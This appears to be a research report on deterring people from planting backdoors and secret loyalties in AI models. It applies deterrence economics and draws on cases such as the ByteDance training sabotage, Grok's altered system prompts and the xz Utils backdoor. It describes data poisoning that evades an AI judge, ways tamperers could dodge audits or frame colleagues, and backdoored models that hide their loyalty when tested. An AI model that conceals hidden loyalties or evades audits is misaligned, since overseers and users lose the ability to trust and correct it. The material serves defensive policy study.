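The standard demonstration that people prefer known odds to unknown ones comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 article *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also holds 100 red and black balls, but the player isn't told how many of each. If drawing a red ball wins a prize, most people would rather draw from the first urn. If black wins instead, they still prefer the first urn.

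No belief about the second urn can justify both choices. A person who avoids it when red wins must think it has fewer than 50 red balls. If the same person also avoids it when black wins, they must think it has fewer than 50 black balls, but the red and black balls total 100. People who make both choices are avoiding the unknown odds themselves, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

An employee who dislikes ambiguity might be deterred by a vague threat that would be too weak if stated precisely. Suppose, as in the inspection game, that every discovery comes in time and leads to the full penalty. If the chance of discovery is d, tampering is worth 9 − 50d years' salary and stops being worthwhile when d reaches 0.18. If the employee knows only that d lies in some range, a simple model of ambiguity aversion takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. In the table, a pessimist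 gives the worst case a weight of 75% and an optimist 25%.

| What the employee knows about d | Value to someone neutral | Value to a pessimist | Value to an optimist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is exactly 0.15 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| It is between 0.05 and 0.25 | +1.5 | −1.0 | +4.0 |
| It is exactly 0.25 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| It is between 0.05 and 0.45 | −3.5 | −8.5 | +1.5 |

Keeping the odds of being caught vague deters pessimists, who assume the odds are high, even when the true odds are too low to deter anyone. But if the true odds are high enough to deter everyone, vagueness can only do harm, because it lets optimists assume they are low enough to risk it.

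*Ambiguity about Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare* (Snow and Warren, 2005) predicts that making the chance of an audit more uncertain leads people who dislike ambiguity to report more income and people who like it to report less. The effect on total revenue therefore depends on how many people there are of each type, which can't be determined from theory.

In *On Ambiguity in Perceptions of Risk* (2011), Loughran, Paternoster and colleagues looked for the effect in data on young people with serious criminal records. When these offenders thought the chance of being caught was low, ambiguity about it strengthened the deterrent, at least for crimes that involved no direct contact with a victim. When they thought the chance was high, ambiguity weakened the deterrent. The same person can thus behave like the pessimist in the second row of the table and the optimist in the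 last. Tampering with a model also involves no contact with a victim, but that similarity is weak evidence that engineers would respond as these young offenders did.

If the pattern carries over, a developer with weak tests should be vague about them, and one with strong tests should say how good they are. But employees might work this out and take vagueness as a sign of weak tests, which would make it less useful.

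Expertise may also reverse ambiguity aversion. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found that people often prefer an uncertain bet to one with known odds when the bet concerns a subject they feel they know. A football fan, for example, may prefer betting on a match to betting on a coin toss. Someone who has built training pipelines for years might similarly trust their hunch that an audit will miss a backdoor. Uncertainty may therefore be least likely to deter the insiders who are best able to tamper.

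### Deterrents that wear off

Police sometimes create uncertainty on purpose with a crackdown, a sudden increase in patrols or arrests aimed at one place or one kind of offence. Sherman (1990) reviewed 18 of them in *Police Crackdowns*. Fifteen seemed to deter offenders at first. The effect soon began to fade in most of the longer ones, sometimes even though the police maintained or increased their effort. But in five cases, offending stayed lower for a while after the crackdown ended.

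Both results make sense if offenders overestimate the risk at first and then learn from experience. During a crackdown, people who offend and get away with it learn that the police can't be everywhere. After it ends, people who have stopped offending take time to notice that the danger has passed. Sherman therefore suggested that police keep crackdowns short and move them unpredictably between targets, so that they benefit from the deterrence that remains after each crackdown and don't continue one after its effect has faded.

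Something similar can happen in offices. Jiang, Siponen and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, followed employees after an organisation began monitoring their internet use. Private use of the internet at work (cyberloafing) fell at first, partly because employees worried about sanctions, but this effect had gone after four months. Monitoring also made employees less willing to help the organisation in ways their jobs did not require, and this effect was still present after four months.

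That side effect could harm an AI developer, since reporting a colleague's odd behaviour is often voluntary. If intrusive monitoring makes staff less willing to speak up, it could lower the chance that tampering is discovered.

This fading may matter less for tampering than for cyberloafing. An employee who watches videos at work every day soon learns whether anyone minds, but hardly anyone tampers with a model often enough to learn the odds that way. Employees can still see how smaller offences are treated. If nobody reacts when people share passwords or skip required reviews, employees may reasonably conclude that nobody would notice a planted backdoor. Rotating intensive audits among teams, as Sherman suggested for police, would at least keep giving staff new evidence that audits happen.

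### When to reveal where the auditors are

Police can tell drivers which roads they are watching or keep it secret. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) works out when each is better. Secrecy spreads a small risk of being caught over every road. If that risk is enough to deter speeding, drivers slow down everywhere, so the police should keep quiet. If it isn't enough, drivers speed everywhere, and the police do better to announce where they are, which at least stops speeding on those roads.

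The same reasoning applies to audits. Suppose a developer has ten models and puts a different employee in charge of each. Each employee faces the usual stakes and can tamper only with their own model. If the test detects 60% of tampering and every alarm leads to the full penalty, an employee is deterred when the chance of an audit exceeds 30%.

| Models the developer can audit | Choice kept secret | Choice announced in advance |
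| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 10 | All 10 tampered with, about 9 get through | 8 tampered with, all 8 get through |
| 4 of 10 | None tampered with | 6 tampered with, all 6 get through |

With two secret audits, each employee faces a 20% chance of being audited and a 12% chance of being caught. Everyone tampers, and the audits catch about one case on average. Announcing which two models will be audited is slightly better than secrecy, because it fully protects those two, though it leaves the other eight unprotected. With four audits, secrecy protects all ten models, while an announcement would leave six unprotected.

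The small advantage of announcing which models auditors will examine disappears if a single employee can choose among all ten, because that employee will pick one the auditors have said they will ignore. Announcing still makes sense if some models matter far more than others. A developer with very few auditors could promise to examine its most powerful model every time and hope that nobody tampers with the rest.

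Tax authorities that use numerical cut-offs to decide whom to audit must choose whether to disclose them. According to Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022), those that do so mostly want to influence how people report their income. But a business that knows the cut-off may report just enough to avoid an audit. Similarly, if an AI developer announced that it would examine every change above a certain size, it would soon receive many changes slightly below that size.

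#### Secret capabilities

Lazear's police hide where they are, but drivers know what a police car can do. An auditor may also want to hide what a test can detect. Green and Long (2019) studied a military version of this problem in *Conceal or Reveal?*. A government that has secretly learned to track a rival's submarines can reveal this to frighten the rival, but that gives the rival a chance to develop a countermeasure. Keeping quiet preserves the advantage for a war.

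One argument is that governments have more reason to reveal a capability if they have others that could replace it, or if the rival couldn't do much about it. They have more reason to conceal one that is irreplaceable and easy to counter.

A developer can tell employees about some of its defences and lose little. If an outside company stores a copy of every change record, employees who know this can't do much with the knowledge except avoid leaving a record. Disclosing a scanner that looks for one particular trace in the weights would do more harm, because a tamperer could remove that trace, or run the scanner in advance if a copy were available.

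So a developer could announce that audits occur, how many there are and what happens to people they expose, while withholding which tests the auditors run and which models they choose. An independent body can reduce the trust this requires by confirming the number of audits and publishing an overall detection rate, as with a private test. A binding promise to audit can also help, since it can specify the number of audits without describing the method.

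Publishing a detection rate also removes some ambiguity, so whether a developer should publish depends on the rate. If auditors catch 60% of planted backdoors in trials, employees who had assumed 20% will be alarmed. If auditors catch 10%, publishing that figure will reassure anyone who was thinking of tampering. But if a developer publishes only good results, people will notice when it publishes nothing in bad years.

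### Bluffing

A developer with poor tests might be tempted to claim good ones. Suppose the real chance of discovery is 0.05, but the developer claims it is 0.30. An employee who thinks the claim is 60% likely to be true, and that the chance is 0.05 if it is false, will estimate the chance of discovery at 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.20. That is just above the 0.18 needed to deter tampering, so the claim would deter the employee without the developer improving its tests.

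If somebody exposes the bluff, the deterrent vanishes immediately, and employees also become less likely to believe the developer's later claims. The developer may later obtain a test that really does give a 0.30 chance of discovery. If employees think this new claim is only 40% likely to be true because the developer lied about the earlier test, their estimate will be 0.15, which is too low to deter them.

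To show that the threat wasn't idle, Olken had government auditors visit one randomly chosen village in each threatened area a few months after the audits were announced. Villages that had this early visit reduced theft no more than other threatened villages did. This suggests that the prospect of the final audit reduced theft, rather than anything the auditors corrected on their first visit. One early audit may have been enough to make the threat believable to every village in the area, but the experiment had no threatened areas without an early visit for comparison.

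An ineffective audit can also undermine the threat of being caught. Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, had people report income in a laboratory game and varied how much of the undeclared income an audit found. People reported more honestly after effective audits but less honestly after ineffective ones. Those who had initially been relatively honest reacted most strongly.

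Only an employee who had tampered with a model would learn directly that an audit had missed something. But staff talk, and if a developer plants backdoors to test its auditors, the people who planted them will know how many the auditors missed. An AI company probably could not keep up a large bluff about its testing for long, because the employees most able to tamper often work near the people who would have to run the tests. Bluffing might work for longer against an outsider who uploads poisoned models to a public site, but that person has less to lose and may be able to upload a harmless test case to see whether it is detected.

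For decades, American intelligence agencies have questioned their staff with polygraphs, or lie detectors, to deter wrongdoing by insiders. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 report, the US National Research Council judged polygraphs too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. It said they might deter spies who believed in them, but that this benefit would shrink as people learned about their weaknesses. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph examinations while he was selling secrets to Moscow. Managers who believe in the test may also stop looking at other evidence, such as an employee's sudden wealth.

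### From tax returns to tampering

The experiments support the idea that people break fewer rules when a real audit becomes more likely. They give little guidance on how much a given chance of discovery would reduce tampering, and in some ways they probably make deterrence look easier than it would be.

A tax authority succeeds if the average taxpayer becomes somewhat more honest, but an AI developer has to worry about the one employee in a thousand who would seriously consider planting a secret loyalty. Average effects are almost no help in predicting what that person would do. People in Olken's villages stole less on average, but a fifth of the money still went missing. Cutting the number of backdoors in an important model to a fifth might not reduce the harm at all if one is enough to do the damage.

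People who would tamper with a model are also unusual in ways the studies can't capture. They have probably thought about the audit for weeks and know how such audits work, and they may have someone backing them. The Minnesota taxpayers who reported less income after a warning were the richest ones, who may also have had the best advice. Most of the workplace studies concern everyday rule-breaking. Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) argue that information security researchers need to examine deterrence theory's assumptions before applying it to a new setting.

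Other differences favour deterrence. A Danish taxpayer who got caught usually owed some money, and an Indonesian official might have had to give some back in public. An engineer caught tampering with a model risks a career and possibly prison. The finding that severity matters little comes largely from studies of making long sentences longer, so it doesn't imply that a threat of prison adds little where people would otherwise expect a quiet dismissal. Planning may also help, because a person who spends weeks preparing a backdoor has time to think about the consequences, unlike a drunk driver or an angry burglar.

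The evidence is most relevant to insiders who would tamper for money, have a lot to lose and believe the tampering would be traced to them if discovered. It is much less relevant to angry or ideological insiders, and hardly relevant to foreign intelligence services or anonymous uploaders, because none of the experiments included either group.

A developer could cheaply reduce some of this uncertainty by asking its staff how likely they think tampering is to be caught. Nagin lists measuring how people perceive enforcement among the main gaps in deterrence research. An anonymous survey couldn't identify a tamperer, and some people would lie. But if most engineers thought an audit had a 2% chance of catching a planted backdoor, the developer would know that its audits were deterring very few people, however good the tests were.

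## From a found backdoor to a punished culprit

In the miller example, investigators identify the culprit in only 40% of the cases they confirm. A better scanner would do little to raise that figure. It might show that the cooking model favours one miller's flour and which phrase triggers this, but any employee, data supplier or outsider with a stolen password could have planted it.

### Evidence that leads to a person

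Investigators have to trace the behaviour to the data or edit that caused it, then to the account that made the change, and finally to the person using the account. If each step succeeds three times out of four, they identify the person about 42% of the time.

For poisoned data, software can help with the first step. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool for models that complete programmers' code. After a user reports a dangerous suggestion, a language model describes what makes the code unsafe, leaving out details an attacker can easily vary, such as variable names. The tool then searches the fine-tuning data for similar code, and the language model checks the closest matches for those that do the same unsafe thing. In most tests, it had to find 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. Gao and colleagues report high accuracy against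 ten kinds of attack, including two designed to evade the tool.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes another method, which uses the model's internal representations instead of reading the data for meaning. It traced a backdoor to the responsible examples with nearly 100% precision, though in a small and easy case where 5% of 5,000 examples were poisoned.

Both methods identify files rather than the people responsible, and a poisoned file from a public website may be traceable only to an anonymous account. Some poisoned data also looks harmless even to a well-informed reader. IAPS describes an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

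The second step depends on records the developer has kept from the start. IAPS recommends recording the web address and date of each document, which model generated each piece of synthetic data, and every filter or change applied. It also recommends that developers record who approved each release and sign their checkpoints cryptographically, so that a substituted checkpoint fails verification.

Tampering during a training run is harder to trace. The weights change constantly, so there is no fixed copy to compare them with, and saving every intermediate state with its data would take an enormous amount of storage. Repeating the run may not help either, because training the same model twice usually gives slightly different weights, and an auditor can't easily tell whether tampering or chance caused the difference.

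The last step fails if someone has stolen the account. IAPS imagines foreign agents taking over several engineers' accounts, and the logs would then show the victims' names. If two people must approve each change, the tamperer also needs an accomplice or a second stolen account. Investigators can also look for evidence outside the training pipeline, such as a payment from the miller. If the tamperer had an AI assistant do the technical work, its chat history may still contain the instructions.

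### Innocent explanations

The beneficiary of a secret loyalty is an obvious suspect, but may have had nothing to do with it.

xAI attributed Grok 4's habit of looking up Elon Musk's views to the model's knowledge of where it came from, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*. That is plausible, but a guilty executive could give the same explanation, and the more often models become loyal to someone by accident, the better the excuse becomes.

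Suppose one model in 50 develops an accidental loyalty to its developer's chief executive, and someone deliberately plants such a loyalty in one model in 1,000. If auditors find a loyalty of this kind, the chance that someone planted it is only about 5%. Now suppose that half of models with planted loyalties hide them whenever they seem to be under test, but only 1% of models with accidental ones do. If the auditors also find that the model hides its loyalty in this way, the chance that someone planted it rises to about 71%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much signs of concealment can strengthen the case that a loyalty was planted. A loyalty to an obscure employee would also be harder to explain as an accident than one to a celebrity.

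Research data can leak into training too. Safety researchers build models with hidden loyalties, and transcripts from these models could end up in the text used to train a real model. An employee accused of tampering might blame such a leak. Investigators could check this by looking for the transcripts in the training data and finding out when they were added. If the developer had kept its records, the excuse probably wouldn't survive a careful investigation. The employee could similarly claim that a backdoor was a natural trojan, a trigger that a clean model acquires by accident.

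Finally, someone may be trying to frame the apparent beneficiary. A rival of the miller could plant a clumsy loyalty to the miller's flour in a model and wait for an auditor to find it. CodeTracer is vulnerable to a related trick because Gao and colleagues assume that users report bad suggestions honestly. Even a loyalty meant to help the miller may be the work of an admirer or an ambitious employee the miller has never met.

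### How suspicion spreads

When several people could have tampered with a model, each person's risk of punishment depends on how suspicious the others look. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem for cyberattacks between states. Several potential attackers face one defender, and at most one of them gets an opportunity to attack. The defender's evidence can suggest an attack when there was none, miss a real attack, or point to the wrong attacker. Punishing an innocent party leaves the defender worse off, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough of who attacked.

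In the notation used for the miller's employee, an attacker in this model goes ahead when

G/S > a₁ − a₀

where G is the gain, S the penalty, a₁ the chance of punishment after attacking and a₀ the chance of punishment after doing nothing. Only the difference between the two chances deters, because a person who will be punished anyway has nothing to lose by attacking.

If a backdoor's traces fit two engineers equally well, and the two are equally likely to tamper, the company should consider each 50% likely to be guilty. If one engineer becomes three times as likely to tamper as the other, those probabilities become 75% and 25%. The less suspected engineer is now safer from punishment and has more reason to tamper. Baliga and colleagues proved that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and they may all attack more.

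They criticise American cyber strategy for focusing on Russia and China, because this encourages other attackers. An AI company that suspected only its foreign staff would likewise make tampering safer for everyone else.

#### When better detection backfires

One of their examples involves Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia, but the same numbers could apply to a company that suspects an engineer and a contractor. The company punishes someone only if it is more than 75% sure of their guilt. Both suspects have the same number of opportunities to tamper. The engineer's gain from tampering equals the penalty 80% of the time and half the penalty otherwise. The contractor's gain equals the penalty half of the time and a quarter of the penalty otherwise. The table shows whom the evidence points to, depending on who tampered.

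| Who tampered | Scanner | Points to the engineer | Points to the contractor | Nothing found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | Old | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Engineer | New | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Contractor | Old or new | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With the old scanner, evidence against the engineer is correct 76% of the time, just enough for the company to act on it. Evidence against the contractor is always correct. The threat of punishment deters both when their gain is small, so the engineer takes 80% of opportunities to tamper and the contractor takes 50%.

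The new scanner finds every backdoor the engineer plants, but a third of them look like the contractor's work. At the old rates of tampering, evidence against the contractor would be correct only 38% of the time, so the company stops acting on it. The contractor no longer risks punishment and tampers at every opportunity. Some of those backdoors look like the engineer's work, so evidence against the engineer is now correct only 62% of the time, and the company stops acting on that too. Both now tamper whenever they can, even though the scanner misses fewer backdoors than before.

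This result depends on Baliga and colleagues' assumption that attackers keep their gain even if someone discovers the attack, so only punishment can deter them. That assumption often fails for AI models. If the new scanner found the engineer's backdoors before anyone could use them, the engineer would gain nothing by planting them. Better detection with poor attribution is therefore most likely to backfire when discovery comes too late to prevent the attacker's gain.

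Better evidence can weaken deterrence even when there is only one suspect. In a second example, an alarm follows 75% of attacks but also occurs 25% of the time when there is no attack. The attacker's gain is a third of the penalty, and the defender punishes only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The attacker attacks 25% of the time. The defender then gets a new kind of evidence that proves guilt in a third of the attacks that cause an alarm, and the attack rate rises to 33%. An alarm without the new evidence is now less convincing, so the defender punishes after only a third of such alarms, down from two thirds of all alarms before.

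Similarly, a developer that installed excellent access logs might become reluctant to act whenever the logs showed nothing. A skilled tamperer who could avoid being logged would then be safer than before. The developer could prevent this by committing in advance to act on other evidence as well.

Other improvements, such as reducing false alarms, always strengthen deterrence in the model. So does detecting more attacks, if the evidence always identifies the right attacker or if the newly detected attacks are as easy to attribute as the rest.

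#### False flags and fixed policies

An attacker who can imitate others will tend to choose someone who already looks suspicious. Baliga and colleagues found that the most tempting attackers to imitate are those who are aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. They cite American officials who said that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to attack the 2018 Winter Olympics. Investigators can also blame the wrong party when no one is trying to deceive them. In 1998 the US Defense Department blamed Iraq for break-ins to its networks that three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel had carried out.

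An engineer with an unusual coding style and a known grudge would therefore be an attractive person to frame. Investigators should be wary of evidence that fits such a suspect too neatly, especially if many colleagues could have produced it.

If the defender can commit to a punishment policy in advance, each attacker attacks less often, or at least no more often. Under the best policy, the defender punishes more after some kinds of evidence but may punish less when the evidence is very ambiguous. The defender also concentrates on the attackers who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive.

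The available penalties also matter. In the model, adding a harsher penalty to the defender's options always helps, but adding a milder one can do harm, because the defender will be tempted to use it instead of the harsh one when the evidence is uncertain. An AI company that can let a suspect leave quietly may prefer this to a public accusation it would have to prove, and employees who expect that have less to fear.

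### Punishing the innocent

The economist I. P. L. Png showed in 1986 that punishing innocent people weakens deterrence because it makes obeying the rules less rewarding. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, illustrate this with a $50 fine. If offenders have a 50% chance of conviction, they pay $25 on average, so anyone who would gain less than that is deterred. If innocent people have a 10% chance of conviction, they pay $5 on average. Offending then adds only $20 to the average fine, so people who would gain between $20 and $25 are no longer deterred.

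In the inspection game, the miller's employee stopped tampering when the chance of discovery reached 0.18. If an honest employee also had a chance w of suffering the full penalty, the threshold would rise to 0.18 + 0.8w. Suppose the company audits 30% of models, the test wrongly flags 3% of clean ones, and the company punishes the employee responsible after every alarm. Then w is 0.009, and the threshold rises only to about 0.19. If the test flagged a third of clean models, the threshold would rise to 0.26.

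Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objects that Png's argument doesn't apply to every kind of mistake. A court may convict someone of a crime that never happened, which Lando calls a mistake about the act, or convict the wrong person of a real crime, which is a mistake about identity. Mistakes about identity don't directly change the incentive to offend, because people face the same risk of being blamed for someone else's crime whether or not they commit one themselves.

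Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that whenever a court convicts the wrong person for a real crime, the actual culprit goes free. In their example, when people face a 10% chance of being convicted for someone else's crime, an offender's chance of rightful conviction falls from 50% to 40%. The difference between offending and not offending is again $20.

Lando considers this kind of effect too small to matter much in ordinary crime. Suppose there is one wrongful conviction for every ten offences, and each wrongful conviction prevents an investigation that would have had a 30% chance of catching the real offender. Eliminating wrongful convictions would then raise an offender's chance of conviction by only three percentage points. But Lando makes an exception for offenders who frame somebody else, because they can expect the mistake to protect them.

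An AI company could make both kinds of mistake. If it blames an engineer for an accidental loyalty, it is mistaken about the act, and Png's argument applies directly. It could also blame the wrong engineer for a real backdoor, which is a mistake about identity, and the person who planted it may still work there. A mistake about identity could do more harm here than in Lando's calculation, because a skilled insider may be able to choose whose name appears in the logs.

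There are further reasons to avoid wrongful accusations. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) point out that punishing the innocent and acquitting the guilty no longer have equal effects on deterrence if people dislike risk. *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* argues that a criminal record carries less stigma if many people who have one are innocent. If AI companies often dismissed people on weak evidence, other employers might similarly stop treating such a dismissal as a serious mark against someone, which would remove a large part of the penalty an engineer has to fear.

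### What happened to four suspected tamperers

No court is publicly known to have punished anyone for planting a backdoor in a language model's weights. The closest cases involve sabotaged training, altered instructions and ordinary software.

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that founded TikTok, confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training in a research project. Accounts on Chinese social media described weeks of unexplained failures before colleagues found the cause. ByteDance had dismissed the intern in August and informed the intern's university and industry bodies. It said the interference had not affected its commercial products and that rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated. In November it sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The intern reportedly denied responsibility. A month later, a paper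 with the intern as lead author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the accusation did not immediately end the intern's research career.

Both xAI cases involved Grok's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. In February 2025, users who asked Grok for its instructions found one telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and users noticed within hours. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change and got around its review process. It promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock. In neither case did xAI publicly name anyone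 or announce a penalty. Outsiders therefore had only the company's word for who was responsible, and other employees learned little about what would happen to them if they did the same.

Davis Lu, a software developer in the United States, received a much harsher penalty of four years in prison. After a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities, he planted code that crashed his employer's servers. He also wrote a "kill switch" that would lock out other users if the company disabled his account. When the company suspended him in September 2019, the switch locked out thousands of employees around the world. Investigators traced malicious code to his user account, and the switch's name was an abbreviation of "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the system that managed the company's accounts. They also found internet searches about hiding processes and deleting files quickly.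 A jury convicted him in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him that August, almost six years after the lockout.

Lu's kill switch resembled a backdoor triggered by his own dismissal. The case shows that punishing a suspected tamperer can be dangerous if the company hasn't first checked what else they may have planted. It also shows how much a culprit's carelessness can help investigators.

The backdoor in xz Utils, a free data-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system, was planted far more carefully. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the program for about two years, became one of its maintainers, and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that could let the holder of a secret key control affected computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March after noticing that remote logins took about half a second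 longer than usual. The backdoor had not yet reached the stable versions of the main Linux systems. GitHub suspended the account, but nobody has publicly established who was behind it, and no arrest is known. Most of the timestamps on Jia Tan's work suggested China and a few suggested Eastern Europe, so at least some of them may have been faked.

All four cases came to light through side effects: failed training runs, strange answers, crashed servers and slow logins. A well-made backdoor in a model might cause none of these. The companies could identify insiders because they controlled the accounts and records, but a volunteer project had no way to check who Jia Tan was. Jia Tan still lost two years of work when the backdoor was discovered. All four cases became public, so they can't show how often companies settle such matters quietly or never identify the tamperer.

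### How attackers differ

The people who might tamper with a model have different things to gain and lose, and different alternatives.

| Attacker | Possible gain | Penalty that could reach them | Alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee who tampers for money | A bribe | Dismissal, damages, prison | A well-paid honest career |
| Criminal group | Passwords, manipulated trading advice | Prison, if police can reach them | Ransomware, data theft |
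| Vendor of data or models | More sales of its own products | Lost customers, lawsuits | Honest sales |
| State intelligence service | Secrets, military advantage | Sanctions, retaliation | Ordinary hacking, human spies |
| Ideologue or terrorist group | Progress for a cause | Prison, military retaliation | Propaganda, cruder attacks |
| Leader of an AI company | Power over the company's users | Removal, lawsuits, prison, if outsiders can investigate | Openly directing what the model does |

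Employees are the easiest to deter by punishment, because they have a lot to lose and the company controls the records that could expose them. The ByteDance and Lu cases show that companies and courts sometimes punish them. But American law on insiders who abuse legitimate access remains largely untested, so the realistic penalty may be dismissal or a civil claim.

An established vendor may be even easier to deter, because its customers can leave without knowing which employee planted a backdoor. Suppose a vendor faces the same stakes as the miller's employee, but attribution is certain because everyone knows who supplied the model. The chance of a penalty then rises from about 0.10 to 0.24, and the value of tampering falls from +2.4 to −3.4. The vendor could still blame a rogue employee or somebody else's data. The threat of losing customers also has no effect on an anonymous uploader, who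 has none.

Criminals who live where the police won't pursue them have less to fear, but other crimes pay them better than tampering with models. IAPS considers a scheme in which someone biases the models that investors use for advice and buys shares before the advice moves the market. It doubts this would be profitable, since the effect on trading is unpredictable, regulators watch for unusual trades, and the scheme takes more technical work than simpler frauds.

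A state service can lose years of preparation, as whoever was behind Jia Tan did, but its officers are much less likely to be tried in court. It may also be able to blame others, which makes diplomatic penalties uncertain. The defender's best chance is usually to make the operation likely to fail, so that the service uses its time and best hacking tools elsewhere.

Ideologues may accept punishment or even welcome the publicity of a trial, but they still want their plan to work, so a high chance of early discovery could deter some of them. IAPS expects terrorist groups to try simple attacks, such as crudely poisoning public data, because they lack money and expertise. These attacks should be among the easiest to detect.

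Leaders who control the audit can choose who investigates them, or blame a junior employee. IAPS cites Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as examples of what can happen when powerful executives are not accountable. Volkswagen is the most relevant, because its cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Outside researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, and the company agreed to a US settlement of up to $14.7 billion. Leaders can still be punished, but outsiders need enough access to find the evidence themselves.

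A leader also has the legal option of stating openly whose interests the model should favour. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with such an open loyalty. A leader who expects the market or the public to reject the loyalty has more reason to keep it secret.

### Moving to easier targets

A deterred attacker may tamper with something else instead, which criminologists call displacement. This is mainly a problem with supply-chain attackers, who can choose among many websites, datasets and tools, whereas most insiders can tamper only where they work.

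Suppose an anonymous attacker can upload a poisoned model to any of ten websites. A successful attack is worth 10, preparing one costs 1, and no penalty is possible. If nobody checks the uploads, the attacker gains 9. Nine of the sites then introduce tests that find 95% of poisoned models in time, which lowers the expected gain from attacking any of them to −0.5. The tenth site finds only 20%, so the attacker goes there and still expects to gain 7. Protecting nine of the ten sites has achieved very little.

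But if the tenth site has a tenth as many users, a successful attack there is worth only 1. The expected gain is then −0.2, and the attacker gives up. Displacement therefore does the most damage when the poorly guarded targets are as valuable as the guarded ones. A small dataset that all the major developers use could be one such poorly guarded target, since poisoning it might affect every model they train.

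Displacement isn't inevitable. Police guards in Buenos Aires did not clearly push car theft into nearby blocks, although thieves only had to walk to the next street. Moving to another AI company is much harder than that for an engineer. A state intelligence service can switch companies more easily, because it can recruit someone else at a less careful one.

If a company quietly dismisses a suspected tamperer, another developer may hire that person without knowing why they left. ByteDance reduced this risk by informing the intern's university and industry bodies. Such warnings increase the penalty, but they also make a wrongful accusation more damaging, so a company should have strong evidence before it gives one.
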